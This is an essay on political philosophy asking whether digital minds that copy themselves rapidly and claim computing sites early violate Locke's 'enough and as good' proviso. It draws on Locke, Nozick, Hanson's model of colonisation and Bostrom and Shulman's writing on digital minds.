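# The Lockean proviso and early claims to resources by rapidly copying minds

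## The question and the ideas it depends on

The Lockean proviso is a condition on how a person may come to own something that nobody owned before. It is named after the English philosopher John Locke, who held in the late seventeenth century that people may take land and goods from the common stock at least where "enough and as good" remains for others. The American philosopher Robert Nozick revived a weaker form of the condition in 1974, and philosophers still disagree about what it requires and whether property needs any such condition. Most of their cases concern human beings, who multiply slowly. A mind that ran on computer hardware could copy itself rapidly, and its copies could claim computing power, energy or space before anyone else did. The question is whether such early claims violate the proviso, and what the early copiers owe to minds that come into existence later.

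In a simple example, there are 1,000 equally good sites, each able to run exactly one mind, and nobody owns any of them. Ten founders take one site each. One founder then starts copying itself. Its lineage, meaning the founder and every copy descended from it, doubles each month, and each new copy claims a free site. The other nine founders do not copy themselves at first. By month 10, the lineage holds 991 sites, the other nine founders hold one each, and none are free. In month 12, those nine create 100 new minds. These are latecomers, meaning minds that come into existence after others have claimed the resources. None of them can run unless somebody gives up, lends or rents out a site.

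Several views about who, if anyone, has a complaint are worth taking seriously. The latecomers have no site to run on, but they did not exist when the sites were claimed. The nine founders have lost the chance to expand, though they chose not to copy themselves during the months when they could have. Members of the lineage can point out that they pushed nobody off a site and that each of them holds one site, just as each of the nine does. Perhaps the latecomers should blame the nine, who created them when every site already had an owner.

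The existing literature does not settle the matter either. The nearest published discussion may be *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023). Bostrom and Shulman expect fast-growing populations of robots and digital minds to make unclaimed resources much more important, above all in outer space. They doubt that existing property arrangements offer a stable framework there, and they recommend supplementing the Outer Space Treaty. Applying Locke's condition to copied minds goes a step further, and the verdicts on the 1,000-site example are inferences from what Locke, Nozick and their successors wrote about human beings.

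### How an unowned thing becomes someone's property

Most people own what they own because somebody sold it, gave it or left it to them. That person got it from someone else, and so on back to a first owner. Philosophers call this first step original appropriation, the act by which something nobody owns becomes someone's private property. The philosopher Bas van der Vossen (2009) describes the act as unilateral, meaning that the taker does not need anyone's agreement.

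Locke argued that people can come to own an unowned thing by working on it, because they own their labour and mix it with the thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* collects several objections. Nozick pointed out that if he pours his can of tomato juice into the sea, he loses the juice and does not gain the sea. It is also unclear why mixing should work only on unowned things, since a person can just as well labour on a neighbour's field. An older account, first occupancy, rests on the simpler fact that the first user of a piece of land, unlike everyone who comes later, did not have to displace anybody. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne, in a discussion for Liberty Fund (2013), prefers to speak of staking a claim. In his standard case, someone publicly marks off an area and announces which rights over it he is claiming. Vallentyne thinks labour helps to justify ownership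 only where local convention treats it as a way of staking a claim.

A copy that starts up on a free site does rather well by all of these accounts, since it displaces nobody, works there, and can announce its claim in the same second. If the lineage did something wrong, the fault probably lies in the conditions under which claiming creates ownership, such as the proviso, rather than in the act of claiming.

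### Liberty to use, right to exclude

Ownership combines liberty-rights and claim-rights. You have a liberty-right to do something if you have no duty not to do it, and a claim-right if other people have an enforceable duty to you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* uses the example of scratching your nose. You have a liberty-right to scratch it if you have no duty not to, and a claim-right against interference if others have an enforceable duty to leave you alone. At the start of the 1,000-site example, every founder has a liberty-right to use site 500 and nobody has a claim-right to it, so two founders may race for it and the loser isn't wronged. Once a copy has appropriated the site, it has a claim-right to it and everyone else has lost the liberty to use it.

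A full legal title typically consists of the liberty to use a thing, the right to exclusive possession, the power to let others in and the power to transfer the whole title, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004). A person who merely shelters under a tree can expect others not to shove her out, but her right ends when she walks away. Similarly, a copy of a digital mind that merely occupied its site would lose its right to the site when it shut down. A copy that owned the site could pause for a year and then return, or collect rent from a latecomer in the meantime.

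People can shut others out of resources without owning them. In *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice*, the political philosophers Steiner and Vallentyne (2009) imagine someone in a crowded world who claims no property but destroys natural resources on a huge scale. Under a proviso that governs only appropriation, this would not be unjust. They also discuss a case from the philosopher Eric Mack, in which a group of people form a ring around someone without touching her. If they are permitted to stand there, she cannot move without violating their rights over their own bodies. Steiner and Vallentyne conclude that a plausible theory needs a proviso on use as well as one on appropriation. Applied to copying, their argument implies that the lineage could not avoid the problem by renouncing ownership, because the 100 latecomers would be just as stuck if its members never stopped running.

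### Self-ownership

Libertarians, who have worked hardest on these questions, usually start from the person rather than the land. Self-ownership is the idea that each person has the same rights over herself that a full owner has over a thing. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, a critic of the idea, wrote that a person owns himself when he has all the control over himself that a master would have over him if he were a slave. According to Steiner and Vallentyne, a full owner controls how others use the thing, can transfer her rights over it, can demand compensation for unauthorised use, can use force to enforce her rights, and cannot lose them without consenting.

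The contentious step is from owning oneself to owning parts of the world. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, describes libertarians as believing that people can use their self-owned powers to acquire potentially unlimited and unequal amounts of worldly resources, and hold them with a right as strong as the right to their own persons. Many libertarians hold weaker views. Some reject full self-ownership because it seems to forbid even trivial intrusions, such as a speck of pollution drifting onto someone's skin. Others defend property on different grounds, for instance that people need secure control of things to pursue long projects.

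Self-ownership seems to give a founding mind the freedom to copy itself, since copying is a use of its own powers. But if each copy is a mind with the same standing, each copy also owns itself, so the founder does not own its copies and has no automatic title to the sites they claim.

Self-ownership also gives little protection to someone who owns nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on libertarianism observes that if other people own all the land, a self-owner may not do anything without their consent, because every action takes up space and uses resources. A landless human still has a physical location, but a latecomer without a site cannot run, so it cannot think or act, and its self-ownership is useless until someone gives it access to a site.

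### Why a taking needs justifying to everyone else

When a copy claims a site in month 3, it changes what nine other founders may do, and none of them had a say. This is the root of a long-standing objection. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf could not see how one man's merely seizing a thing could reduce the rights of others unless they agreed to it. Immanuel Kant thought that first takers could hold things only provisionally, until a shared legal order settled who owns what on terms fair to all. Spafford (2020), in *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?*, states the modern version in three steps:

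1. Morally equal people cannot impose obligations on one another without consent.
2. A power to appropriate unilaterally would be a power to impose such obligations, since everyone else would have to keep off the thing.
3. So nobody has the power to appropriate unilaterally.

*Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*, by van der Vossen, contains the best-developed Lockean reply. Suppose Andy, who used to shave his head, lets his hair grow. Beth now has a duty not to touch his hair, though he never asked for her consent. Andy has not set himself up as her superior, because Beth already had a duty not to touch him without permission, and he only changed the facts to which it applies. Van der Vossen thinks appropriation works the same way. Everyone already has a duty to respect as owner whoever performs the right act, on the right object, under the right conditions, so a person who meets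 those conditions becomes an owner without creating a new moral rule.

Spafford answers that the two cases differ. Touching Andy's hair without permission was forbidden even while he was bald, whereas anyone was permitted to use the unowned field until someone claimed it, so the appropriator has taken a freedom away. This does seem to be a real difference. Whether it defeats van der Vossen depends on a further premise, that equals may never add to one another's requirements without consent. Spafford offers this premise on behalf of the argument's defenders but does little to prove it.

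The dispute matters here because it separates two complaints that someone might bring against the lineage. One is that claimants have no authority to tell others where they may not go. That complaint is available from the very first claim, with 999 sites still free, and it applies to the other nine founders' sites as much as to the lineage's. Van der Vossen says explicitly that leaving "enough and as good" would not answer it, because it concerns standing and not the supply of goods. If it succeeds, all ten founders hold their sites without right, no matter how fast anyone copied. Spafford accepts a similar conclusion in a book chapter where he treats ownership as a form of authority over others. He argues that legitimate authority needs consent and that nobody has ever given it, so nobody owns any natural resources.

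The complaint about loss, by contrast, grows as the free sites run out, and the speed of copying can be decisive. The proviso addresses this complaint, so any verdict under the proviso assumes that unilateral appropriation is possible. There is some reason to grant this assumption. As Locke remarked, people would starve if they had to wait for everyone's permission before eating. Nor can anyone ask permission of minds that do not exist yet.

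### Minds that copy themselves

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computing hardware. It might be an upload, which is a person's brain scanned and recreated in software, or an artificial system with no human original. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare its reproduction with ours. A human child takes nine months of gestation and fifteen to twenty years to mature, and it inherits none of its parents' knowledge. A digital mind with access to hardware could duplicate itself in the time it takes to copy a file. The copy would be mature from the start and could begin copying itself at once, so a population might double in minutes or hours, much faster than the monthly doubling in the 1,000-site example.

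Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect running a digital mind to become far cheaper than supporting a human body, and they note that hardware can multiply as long as its output pays for its manufacture. Growth then continues until something else runs short. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine, for example, an upload that wants as large a "clan" (their closest term to "lineage") as possible. Its copies share this wish and keep copying themselves until the clan can no longer pay for electricity and computing.

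For the proviso, how soon copies can act may matter more than how many there are. A human couple with a large family adds no new claimants to land for many years, because infants cannot stake claims, whereas every copy can stake one on the day it first runs.

It is less clear whether the copies count as many people or one. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. If each copy is a new person, 991 people hold one site each. If the copies are all the same person, one person holds 991 of the 1,000 sites, which looks a good deal worse. The 1,000-site example treats each copy as a separate mind with its own claim, though Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies may also share some rights and responsibilities as a group.

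The example assumes that digital minds can hold moral claims. Bostrom and Shulman think that a suitable program could be conscious whatever hardware it runs on, and they reject the contrary view of philosophers such as John Searle. But they acknowledge considerable disagreement about what makes a system conscious and what gives it moral status. If the assumption is false, the example becomes a familiar one in which the copies are equipment that their owner has placed on 991 sites, and the latecomers have no complaint of their own because they can't hold moral claims either.

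### Three families of answer

Philosophers who grant that people can appropriate without asking differ over how much they must leave.

Those who reject any proviso, such as Murray Rothbard and Jan Narveson, would let each copy keep the site it claimed first, however little remained for others. Nozick's proviso allows someone to appropriate a resource even if this leaves others nothing to appropriate, as long as losing the use of that resource doesn't make them worse off. Left-libertarians such as Henry George and Hillel Steiner hold that everyone has a claim to an equally valuable share of natural resources, so anyone who takes more owes compensation to those left with less.

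## How fast copying uses up a common stock

Anyone who accepts a proviso has to ask how much a claimant leaves for others. In the 1,000-site example, almost half the sites remain after nine months and none remain after ten.

### The arithmetic of doubling

After n months, the lineage has 2^n members, each holding one site. The other founders still hold nine of the 1,000 sites, so 991 − 2^n sites are free until the lineage runs out of room.

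| Month | Sites the lineage holds | Free sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 990 |
| 3 | 8 | 983 |
| 6 | 64 | 927 |
| 7 | 128 | 863 |
| 8 | 256 | 735 |
| 9 | 512 | 479 |
| 10 | 991 | 0 |

In month 8 the lineage and the other nine founders hold 265 sites, and almost three-quarters of the stock is still free. In month 9 they hold 521, which leaves 479. Each of the lineage's 512 members then tries to start one more copy, but 33 of them fail because no sites are left. The lineage ends up with 991 sites.

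A claimant that takes a steady 99 sites a month would also finish the stock in month 10, but half of the free sites would be gone by month 5, and everyone could see that they were running out. The doubling lineage holds only 32 sites in month 5. It takes most of the stock after that, because each doubling takes as many sites as the lineage has taken in its whole history.

A thousand times as many sites would last only twice as long. With a million sites instead of a thousand, the same lineage would run out of room in month 20 instead of month 10. A version of the proviso that depended only on what remained at the moment of each claim would permit every claim up to month 9 in the thousand-site case. It is a further question whether the wrong, if there is one, lies in the last claims or in the whole series.

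The number of sites a lineage gets also depends on when it starts copying. Suppose a second founder copies itself at the same monthly rate but starts later, while the other eight never copy. Suppose also that in the final month the two lineages divide the remaining sites in proportion to the number of copies each is trying to start.

| Delay of the second founder | First lineage's final sites | Second lineage's final sites |
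|---|---|---|
| None | 496 | 496 |
| 1 month | 661 | 331 |
| 3 months | 882 | 110 |
| 5 months | 962 | 30 |

If the second founder starts copying k months after the first, the first lineage will be 2^k times as large as the second, however many sites there are. Even if the second founder is equally able and keen to expand, a three-month delay leaves it with 386 fewer sites than it would have had without the delay.

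A difference in copying speed is worse for the slower lineage than a late start, because the gap keeps widening. If two lineages start together and one doubles half as often, it ends with roughly the square root of the number of sites the faster one gets. With about 1,000 sites in total, the slower lineage gets about 31 and the faster one about 961. With a million sites, the slower lineage gets about 1,000.

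If all ten founders copied from the start, they would use up the stock in month 7, with 100 sites each. So a founder that expects others to copy has a reason to copy first, even if it has no use for the copies yet.

### Why space does not solve the problem

Space contains far more than 1,000 sites, but a fast copier may not always leave enough for others, because reaching those sites takes time. A population that spreads in all directions at a constant speed v fills a sphere of radius vt after time t, so the volume it has reached grows with the cube of time, and doubling the time gives eight times the volume. This growth is fast at first, but exponential growth in the number of copies always overtakes it eventually.

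A sphere of radius R whose surface moves outward at speed v grows in volume at a proportional rate of 3v/R, which falls as the sphere gets larger. A population in that sphere that grows at a constant rate r and needs a fixed amount of room per member can sustain that rate only while 3v/R is at least r. Since nothing travels faster than light, its growth must slow once R reaches 3c/r, where c is the speed of light.

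McInnes worked out this limit in 2002 and called the sphere the light cage. With growth of 1% a year from a sphere the size of the Earth, the population reaches the cage at a radius of 300 light-years after about 8,000 years, according to *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011). If ships travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the radius falls to 30 light-years, but the population reaches the limit only about 700 years sooner. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) applies the same limit to the energy use of a civilisation that already captures the Sun's whole output and needs other stars.

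If a lineage doubles every month and the space it fills doubles too, it can keep up that pace only until it fills a sphere about 0.36 light-years in radius. Past that point, the edge of the sphere would have to move outward faster than light. Starting from a sphere the size of the Earth, the lineage would reach this limit after 87 doublings, a little over seven years. It would still be far from any other star, since none lies within three light-years of the Earth. Nobody seems to have done this calculation for monthly doubling before.

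McInnes saw two possible outcomes when growth outruns the available resources, which *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) summarises as catastrophic collapse or a coordinated, voluntary check on growth. For digital minds there may be a third, in which most attempts to copy fail for want of a site, as 33 of them do in month 10. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, illustrates this with minds spreading along a line. However many offspring each mind produces, on average only one of them will ever find a useful place. On a surface, numbers can grow at most with the square of time.

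After that point, location matters more than copying speed. Minds at the edge still have free sites ahead of them, while those in the interior have none nearby, as in month 10 of the 1,000-site example, even though almost all of the universe is unclaimed. A late start is also a bigger disadvantage than it was in that example, where a founder that waited three months still got 110 sites. If two lineages leave the same place at the same speed, the later one always stays inside the earlier one's sphere and finds only the sites the first left unclaimed.

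### Hanson's race for the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled what colonists would do in such a race. Space in the model is mostly empty, with scattered "oases" such as stars. A seed lands on an oasis and grows into a colony, which then launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light, technology has stopped improving, colonists' values vary or mutate, and each colony acts independently. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in oases no one has reached, so the first seed to land on an oasis gets it. He thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

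The number of surviving seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next region is

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the stock of resources the colony has built up by launch, minus the fixed amount needed for a launcher, C is the amount needed for each seed, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the journey.

Suppose each colony at the apparent leading edge has two surviving successors on average (G = 2). Some colonists could then launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, accept fewer survivors, and pull ahead. Their descendants would become the real leading edge. This process stops only at G = 1, when there is no surplus left to trade for speed. Each colony at a stable leading edge therefore has one surviving successor on average, so a colony that launches 1,000 seeds can expect to lose 999 of them.

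This is a selection effect, so it can happen even if most colonists don't want it. Those who prefer to use their oases for something other than expansion fall behind, leaving only the others at the frontier.

Frontier colonists would spend enormous resources on small advantages. Hanson calculates that if seeds face a constant risk of destruction per unit of distance, a trillion plain seeds are worth the same as a million seeds that are twice as penetrating. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times the resources on each improved seed. Colonists would use up whatever supports rapid growth and ignore whatever yields returns slowly. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that turns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Even those who fell behind would chase the frontier rather than build lasting civilisations, as long as they kept their ancestors' preferences.

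In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later chapter for general readers, Hanson argues that the first colonists in an area take the best oases. Those who arrive later must settle for worse ones and run a greater risk of finding them already occupied. They gain nothing by conquest, because capturing even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth. The mix of colonists in a region long afterwards therefore depends mainly on which of the first arrivals chose to leave someone behind. Hanson offers this forecast tentatively, giving at least a 5% chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

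In Hanson's model, a colony effectively owns the oasis it reaches first, since it can hold it against invaders, but there is no rule about who may take an oasis that nobody has reached. In terms of original appropriation, this is first occupancy without a proviso, although Hanson does not put it that way. Secure titles to distant oases would let their holders take their time getting there. This is one form of the argument that private property prevents destructive races, but somebody would still have to decide who received the titles.

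Anyone imposing such a rule would also have to do it early. Hanson thinks that a strong and stable central government could in principle control the pace of colonisation. While the home region is still growing or innovating quickly, it can overrun colonists who disobey. Once that growth slows and enough independent colonists have left at high speed, the centre's threats and rewards reach them too late to influence them.

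A lineage that cares about more than expansion need not fall far behind one that only wants to expand. If two such lineages set out at about the same time from neighbouring stars, the one that wants to fill the places it settles with good lives can be patient. It can expand as fast as possible and turn to its real aim only when nothing more is within reach. Its seeds must carry extra instructions about what to do at the end, but these are tiny compared with the machinery and stored knowledge that any seed needs. If the instructions slowed the seeds by one part in a trillion, they would trail the other lineage's seeds by a hundredth of a light-year after a journey of ten billion light-years.

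Over an unlimited distance, even a lineage with that handicap would lose, because the faster one would eventually surround it. But the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race ends. Digital minds can also protect their instructions with error-correcting codes, which weakens Hanson's assumption that values mutate along the way. Larger handicaps do reduce a lineage's share, though much less than in a doubling race. By Hanson's figures, a wave moving at 79% of another's speed still covers about half as much volume. He also accepts that colonists could divert a tiny fraction of their resources, at oases far behind the frontier, and remain competitive for a long time.

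This seems right about waste, provided the patient lineage stays patient. It is much less reassuring about distribution. The patient lineage keeps a large share because it was at the frontier from the start, and a mind created behind both waves will find the good oases already owned, whether or not their owners use them well.

### What digital minds could claim

Fast copying would cause problems on Earth long before anyone reached another star. Shulman and Bostrom expect it to bring about, in a fraction of one lifetime, population changes that would take humans several centuries. If producers keep making minds and hardware until a mind's wage only just covers its cost, wages fall towards what a machine needs to keep running as natural resources run short. Those wages might be too low to support humans, or older digital minds that need more computing to do the same work.

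Digital minds may also be able to do more with a given resource than humans can, which adds to the problem created by their numbers. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. They think this would be a powerful argument for giving the energy to the digital minds in a shortage.

They apply the same reasoning to a universal basic income. If digital minds have at least as strong a claim to it as humans do, rapid copying could soon exhaust the budget. Equal payments would then have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Payments aimed at equal benefits would go mostly to minds that are cheap to run, buying a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. In the 1,000-site example, a fund that paid each of the ten founders 100 units in month 0 would pay each of the 521 minds in month 9 less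 than two.

Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this result seems to require either favouring humans over minds with equal moral status and greater need, or restricting how digital minds reproduce. They defend restrictions with a thought experiment. If people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden debris into a biochemical reactor, societies would probably limit how often they did so. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. If such rules would be acceptable for humans with these powers, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that have them. A bond requirement would be directly relevant to the nine founders in the example, who have no sites to offer the latecomers they create.

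Bostrom and Shulman add that a universal safety net covering such minds would need rules on reproduction in the short run, whereas one for humans would need them only in the very long run. They also worry that a society with access to unclaimed resources in space could soon dwarf one without it and leave the other powerless in any conflict. They therefore think societies may be more likely to race to outgrow their rivals than to attack at once and take losses.

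One response is to set shares aside before all the resources have been claimed, so that no one's share depends on who arrives first. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that every person should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no aliens have a claim to them, and that existing humanity as a whole should control a significant fraction, such as 10%. They think the case for the second suggestion is weaker.

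### How many digital minds there could be

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates the number of AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and flexible intelligence. These traits make the systems natural candidates for moral consideration, whether or not they are conscious.

Shiller uses two methods to estimate how many digital minds there could be. The first is to list possible uses, such as virtual friends, research assistants and game characters, and estimate how many customers each might attract and how quickly. The second is to take the computing power of the world's AI chips, assume that some fraction of it runs digital minds, and divide that fraction by the amount one mind needs.

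| Year | By use, median | By use, high estimate | By computing, moderate scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion |

The two methods agree fairly well for 2050, but this depends a lot on the choice of inputs. In the moderate scenario, chips can perform 3.25 × 10^25 operations per second in 2050, and 0.01% of that capacity goes to digital minds. Each mind needs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second, based on a small language model. If a mind needed 10^15 instead, which is one estimate for a human brain, the result would drop from 2.3 billion minds to about 3 million. In the abstract, Shiller puts the 2050 figure at hundreds of millions and warns that the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

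A more serious limitation for the question of early claims is that the model mostly covers minds that people build for their own purposes. Shiller does not expect computing power to be a hard limit on their number, because people want only so many virtual friends and assistants. That reasoning does not apply to minds that want more copies of themselves. Shiller includes a category of "free agents", which pursue their own goals, and notes that without regulation some of them might reproduce and become very numerous, but the model leaves this possibility out.

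Shiller's median population doubles about every ten or eleven months between 2030 and 2035, and about every six years after that. A lineage that began with one mind and doubled every month would pass the 2050 median in month 31. Shiller does not make this calculation, and a real lineage would have to buy, rent or seize chips that already had owners. If it could use all the AI chips in the moderate scenario for 2050, it would fill them in month 45 if each mind needed as little computing as the small language model, and in month 35 if each needed as much as a human brain.

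## What Locke required and what he took for granted

In the *Second Treatise* (1689), Locke holds that God gave the earth to everyone in common, but also that an apple cannot feed anyone until it belongs to that person alone. He concludes that there must be some way to take things from the common stock without asking everyone else, and in Chapter V he tries to explain what it is and how much people may take. Much of his argument depends on the takers being human, with one pair of hands each and children who need years to grow up.

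### From gathering acorns to using money

Locke's basic rule, in section 27, is that people come to own the unowned things they mix their labour with, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". He argues in section 28 that someone who gathers acorns owns them as soon as he picks them up, because nothing he does later, such as boiling or eating them, could make them his if gathering did not.

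Locke's spoilage limit, set out in section 31, allows people to take only as much as they can use before it spoils. Anything more belongs to others. He later applies this rule to land. A farmer owns as much land as he can cultivate, provided he can use what it produces. If grass rots inside his fence, someone else may take that part of the land.

In section 33, Locke explains that enclosing land harmed nobody at first because more was left than people without land could use. Someone who leaves as much as others can use, he argues, might as well have taken nothing. He compares this to a man who takes a long drink from a river and leaves the whole river for the next person. Widerquist (2010) points out in *Lockean Theories of Property* that leaving everyone else an equal share would not meet this standard. Others must still be able to take all they can use, which is possible only with things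 so plentiful that they have no price. In section 34, however, Locke seems to require only that the first taker leave as much as he took.

English common land was an exception, as section 35 explains. The villagers held it jointly under the law, so none of them could fence off part of it without the other commoners' consent. Locke adds that the remainder would not have been as good for the others as the whole had been. In the 1,000-site example, the ten founders could have created such a common in month 0 by agreeing to hold the free sites jointly. The lineage would then have needed permission from the other nine founders for every copy. Without such an agreement, the sites resemble the original common of the world, from which anyone may take.

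Section 36 is probably the most important for the question of copying minds. Locke says there that nature has set a good limit on property by limiting how much people can work and how much they can enjoy. No man could subdue everything by his labour or consume more than a small part of it, so he could not crowd out his neighbour. Locke thought this still held in his own time, and that a family settling in a vacant inland part of America would take too little to give anyone else reason to complain.

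Locke considered population growth. In section 38, he describes how families multiplied and their holdings grew with their needs, until they settled in cities and agreed on boundaries. He cites Abraham and Lot, who agreed to separate when one place no longer had room for both their herds. In section 45, he says that growing numbers and the use of money made land scarce in some places, so communities fixed their borders by treaty and their members' property by law.

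Money gives people a reason to take more than they need. In section 48, Locke describes an island with a hundred families and enough land for a hundred thousand times as many. If the islanders have nothing durable to use as money, none will bother to claim more than their families can consume. But gold does not rot, so a farmer who can sell his surplus for gold can work a huge estate without wasting anything. In section 50, he concludes that by agreeing to use money, people have tacitly agreed to unequal possessions.

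### The dispute over "at least where"

Most readers think that section 27 states a necessary condition, so that people who fail to leave enough and as good for others do not become owners. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued since 1979 that it states only a sufficient condition. On his reading, people who leave enough and as good become owners, but others may too.

In *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, Layman (2015) sets out the evidence for Waldron's view. Part of it is grammatical. A shop that promises refunds "at least where the customer has a receipt" has not ruled out refunds for everyone else. Another part is the order of the chapter. Four paragraphs after the phrase "enough, and as good", Locke asks how much a person may take, as if the question were new, and he mentions only spoilage in his answer. Section 46 is even clearer, because Locke says there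 that people exceed the bounds of just property when something perishes uselessly in their hands, whatever the size of their holdings.

Treating the proviso as a necessary condition would also conflict with Locke's view that everyone's first duty is to preserve himself. In a shortage, people might have to give up their own survival to leave enough for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke’s Political Philosophy* reports a starker version of this objection, in which everyone must starve beside available food because any taking would leave others short and nobody can get everyone's consent. The problem is milder in the 1,000-site example, where no copy could ever claim the last free site, even though leaving it empty would help nobody. John Sanders, whom Layman cites, adds that if people must also leave enough for all future generations, they are allowed to take almost nothing.

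Some evidence also supports the usual reading. Locke repeats "enough and as good" several times, which the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan takes as a sign that the phrase matters to Locke's argument. Locke has said that takers do not need anyone's consent, so he needs some reason why others cannot object, and the absence of harm provides one. Widerquist notes that these passages are full of words such as "injury", "prejudice" and "complaint", which suggest a justification and not merely a description of early times. Locke also says that in the age of plenty there was no room for quarrels over property, which implies that there is room for them later.

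Treating the phrase as a sufficient condition also faces a counterexample, which Widerquist reports from the philosopher Matthew Kramer. A hunter shoots one rhinoceros and leaves plenty for anyone else who wants to shoot one. People who think rhinos are sacred and want the whole herd left alone still have a complaint. Leaving enough for others to take is sufficient only if nobody has a good reason to want the stock left in common.

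Waldron seems to be right about the wording, and section 46 is very hard to reconcile with reading the proviso as a necessary condition. But his reading leaves a gap in Locke's argument, because Locke's main explanation of why others must respect a claim is that it makes them no worse off, and this stops being true once resources are scarce.

Layman finds Waldron's case compelling but still thinks scarcity can do harm. In his view, people have property rights under natural law for the sake of their preservation, which for Locke includes freedom from other people's arbitrary power as well as food and shelter. Once a few people own most of the land, the rest must work on whatever terms the owners set. They may eat better than their ancestors did, but their livelihoods depend on someone else's will. No owner has violated anyone's rights, and one landowner could not solve the problem by dividing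 her estate among her workers, because other large estates would soon replace it. Layman concludes that people then have a duty to form a government that can redistribute property.

He also denies that consent to money justifies the resulting inequality. He thinks Locke cites consent to explain how gold came to have value, and the fact that gold does not spoil to explain how people could rightfully own large estates. Neither point shows that the outcome is acceptable, and Locke holds that nobody can validly consent to live under another's arbitrary power.

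### Where copying breaks the argument

Each copy of a self-copying mind fits Locke's description of a modest taker quite well, since it works and uses only one site. The lineage does not, because its capacity for work and its consumption both double every month until the sites run out. In section 36, holdings stayed small partly because each person could work and use only so much, and partly because there were few people. Copying removes the limit on numbers, though each mind's own limits remain.

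The spare land that reassured Locke would not last long if the population doubled every month. In section 36 he says that the world has enough land for double its inhabitants, which such a population would fill in one month. He also imagines an island with a hundred families and room for ten million. If one of those families doubled in size every month while the others stayed the same, the island would run out of land in month 24.

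Copying also gives minds a reason to make large claims without money, which Locke needed to explain such claims. His islanders without money had no reason to claim more than their families could use, but a mind that wants more copies can always use more sites by enlarging its family. Locke could also say that people had tacitly accepted inequality by using money. The other nine founders have not accepted anything comparable, and the latecomers could not have done so because they did not yet exist.

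Locke expected people to respond to crowding by agreeing on boundaries or moving apart, as Lot did when he took his herds elsewhere. This takes time, and a lineage that claims most of its sites in the last two months of its expansion leaves others very little time to respond. Moving apart also requires somewhere else to go, which the latecomers don't have.

If leaving enough and as good is a necessary condition, the verdict on the lineage depends on how one reads section 33. If the lineage must leave as much as the other nine founders could use by copying themselves, its very first copy breaks the condition, because a mind that can copy itself can use any number of sites. If it must leave only as much as they can use as they are, they need just the sites they already have. The lineage could then take every free site without breaking the condition, at least until someone creates the latecomers.

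Section 34 gives a less extreme result, but it depends on whether we count a single copy or the whole lineage as the taker. A single copy leaves as much as it took if one free site remains. The lineage meets this standard in month 8, when it holds 256 sites and 735 are free, but not in month 9, when it holds 512 and 479 are free.

Varden (2010), in *Lockean Freedom and the Proviso's Appeal to Scientific Knowledge*, points out that Locke also assumes everyone knows what resources there are. New discoveries can change what earlier takers left for others. In her example, a geologist finds oil under some farmers' land, and everyone's fair share has to be recalculated. Similarly, if someone found a way to run two minds on one site, a lineage that had left too little might turn out to have left enough. Varden objects that this gives researchers power over other people's property. In the 1,000-site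 example, the lineage would probably hold most of that power, because it has most of the minds that could do research.

### A rule against waste favours the fast copier

On Waldron's reading, spoilage is the only limit on what a person may appropriate. This limit does not restrict the lineage, because it fills every site with a working copy and leaves nothing idle.

The rule against waste may even count against the nine founders. Suppose that in month 6 one of them fenced off 100 sites for minds that it planned to create in month 12. The sites would stand empty for six months, and section 38 seems to allow any copy to take them. Widerquist notes that by "waste" Locke simply means disuse, so an empty site is wasted even though it does not rot. The founder could keep its claim only by filling the sites at once, so the rule pushes everyone to copy as early as possible.

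Locke was involved in the affairs of the American colonies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory gave Native Americans property in the animals they caught but not in the land where they hunted, which he regarded as vacant. Widerquist cites several scholars who think that the rule against waste served to justify taking land from people who used it less intensively. A lineage that got more use out of each unit of energy than humans do could make the same argument against humans.

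### Who owns what a copy works on

So far each copy has owned the site it claimed. In section 28, however, Locke says that the turfs his servant has cut on common land become Locke's property, without anyone's consent. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson took this as evidence that people can sell their labour, and with it the title to whatever that labour would have earned them. If the copies are servants of the founding mind, that mind owns all 991 sites.

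But a servant has to agree to serve, and a copy cannot agree to anything before it exists. To get around this, the founder might resolve, before copying itself, that the new mind will work for the old one. The copy would then wake up remembering the resolution. If the two are separate people, it is doubtful that the founder's resolution binds the copy, even if the copy remembers making it. If they are the same person, no contract is necessary, and Locke was wrong that one person's labour could never subdue very much.

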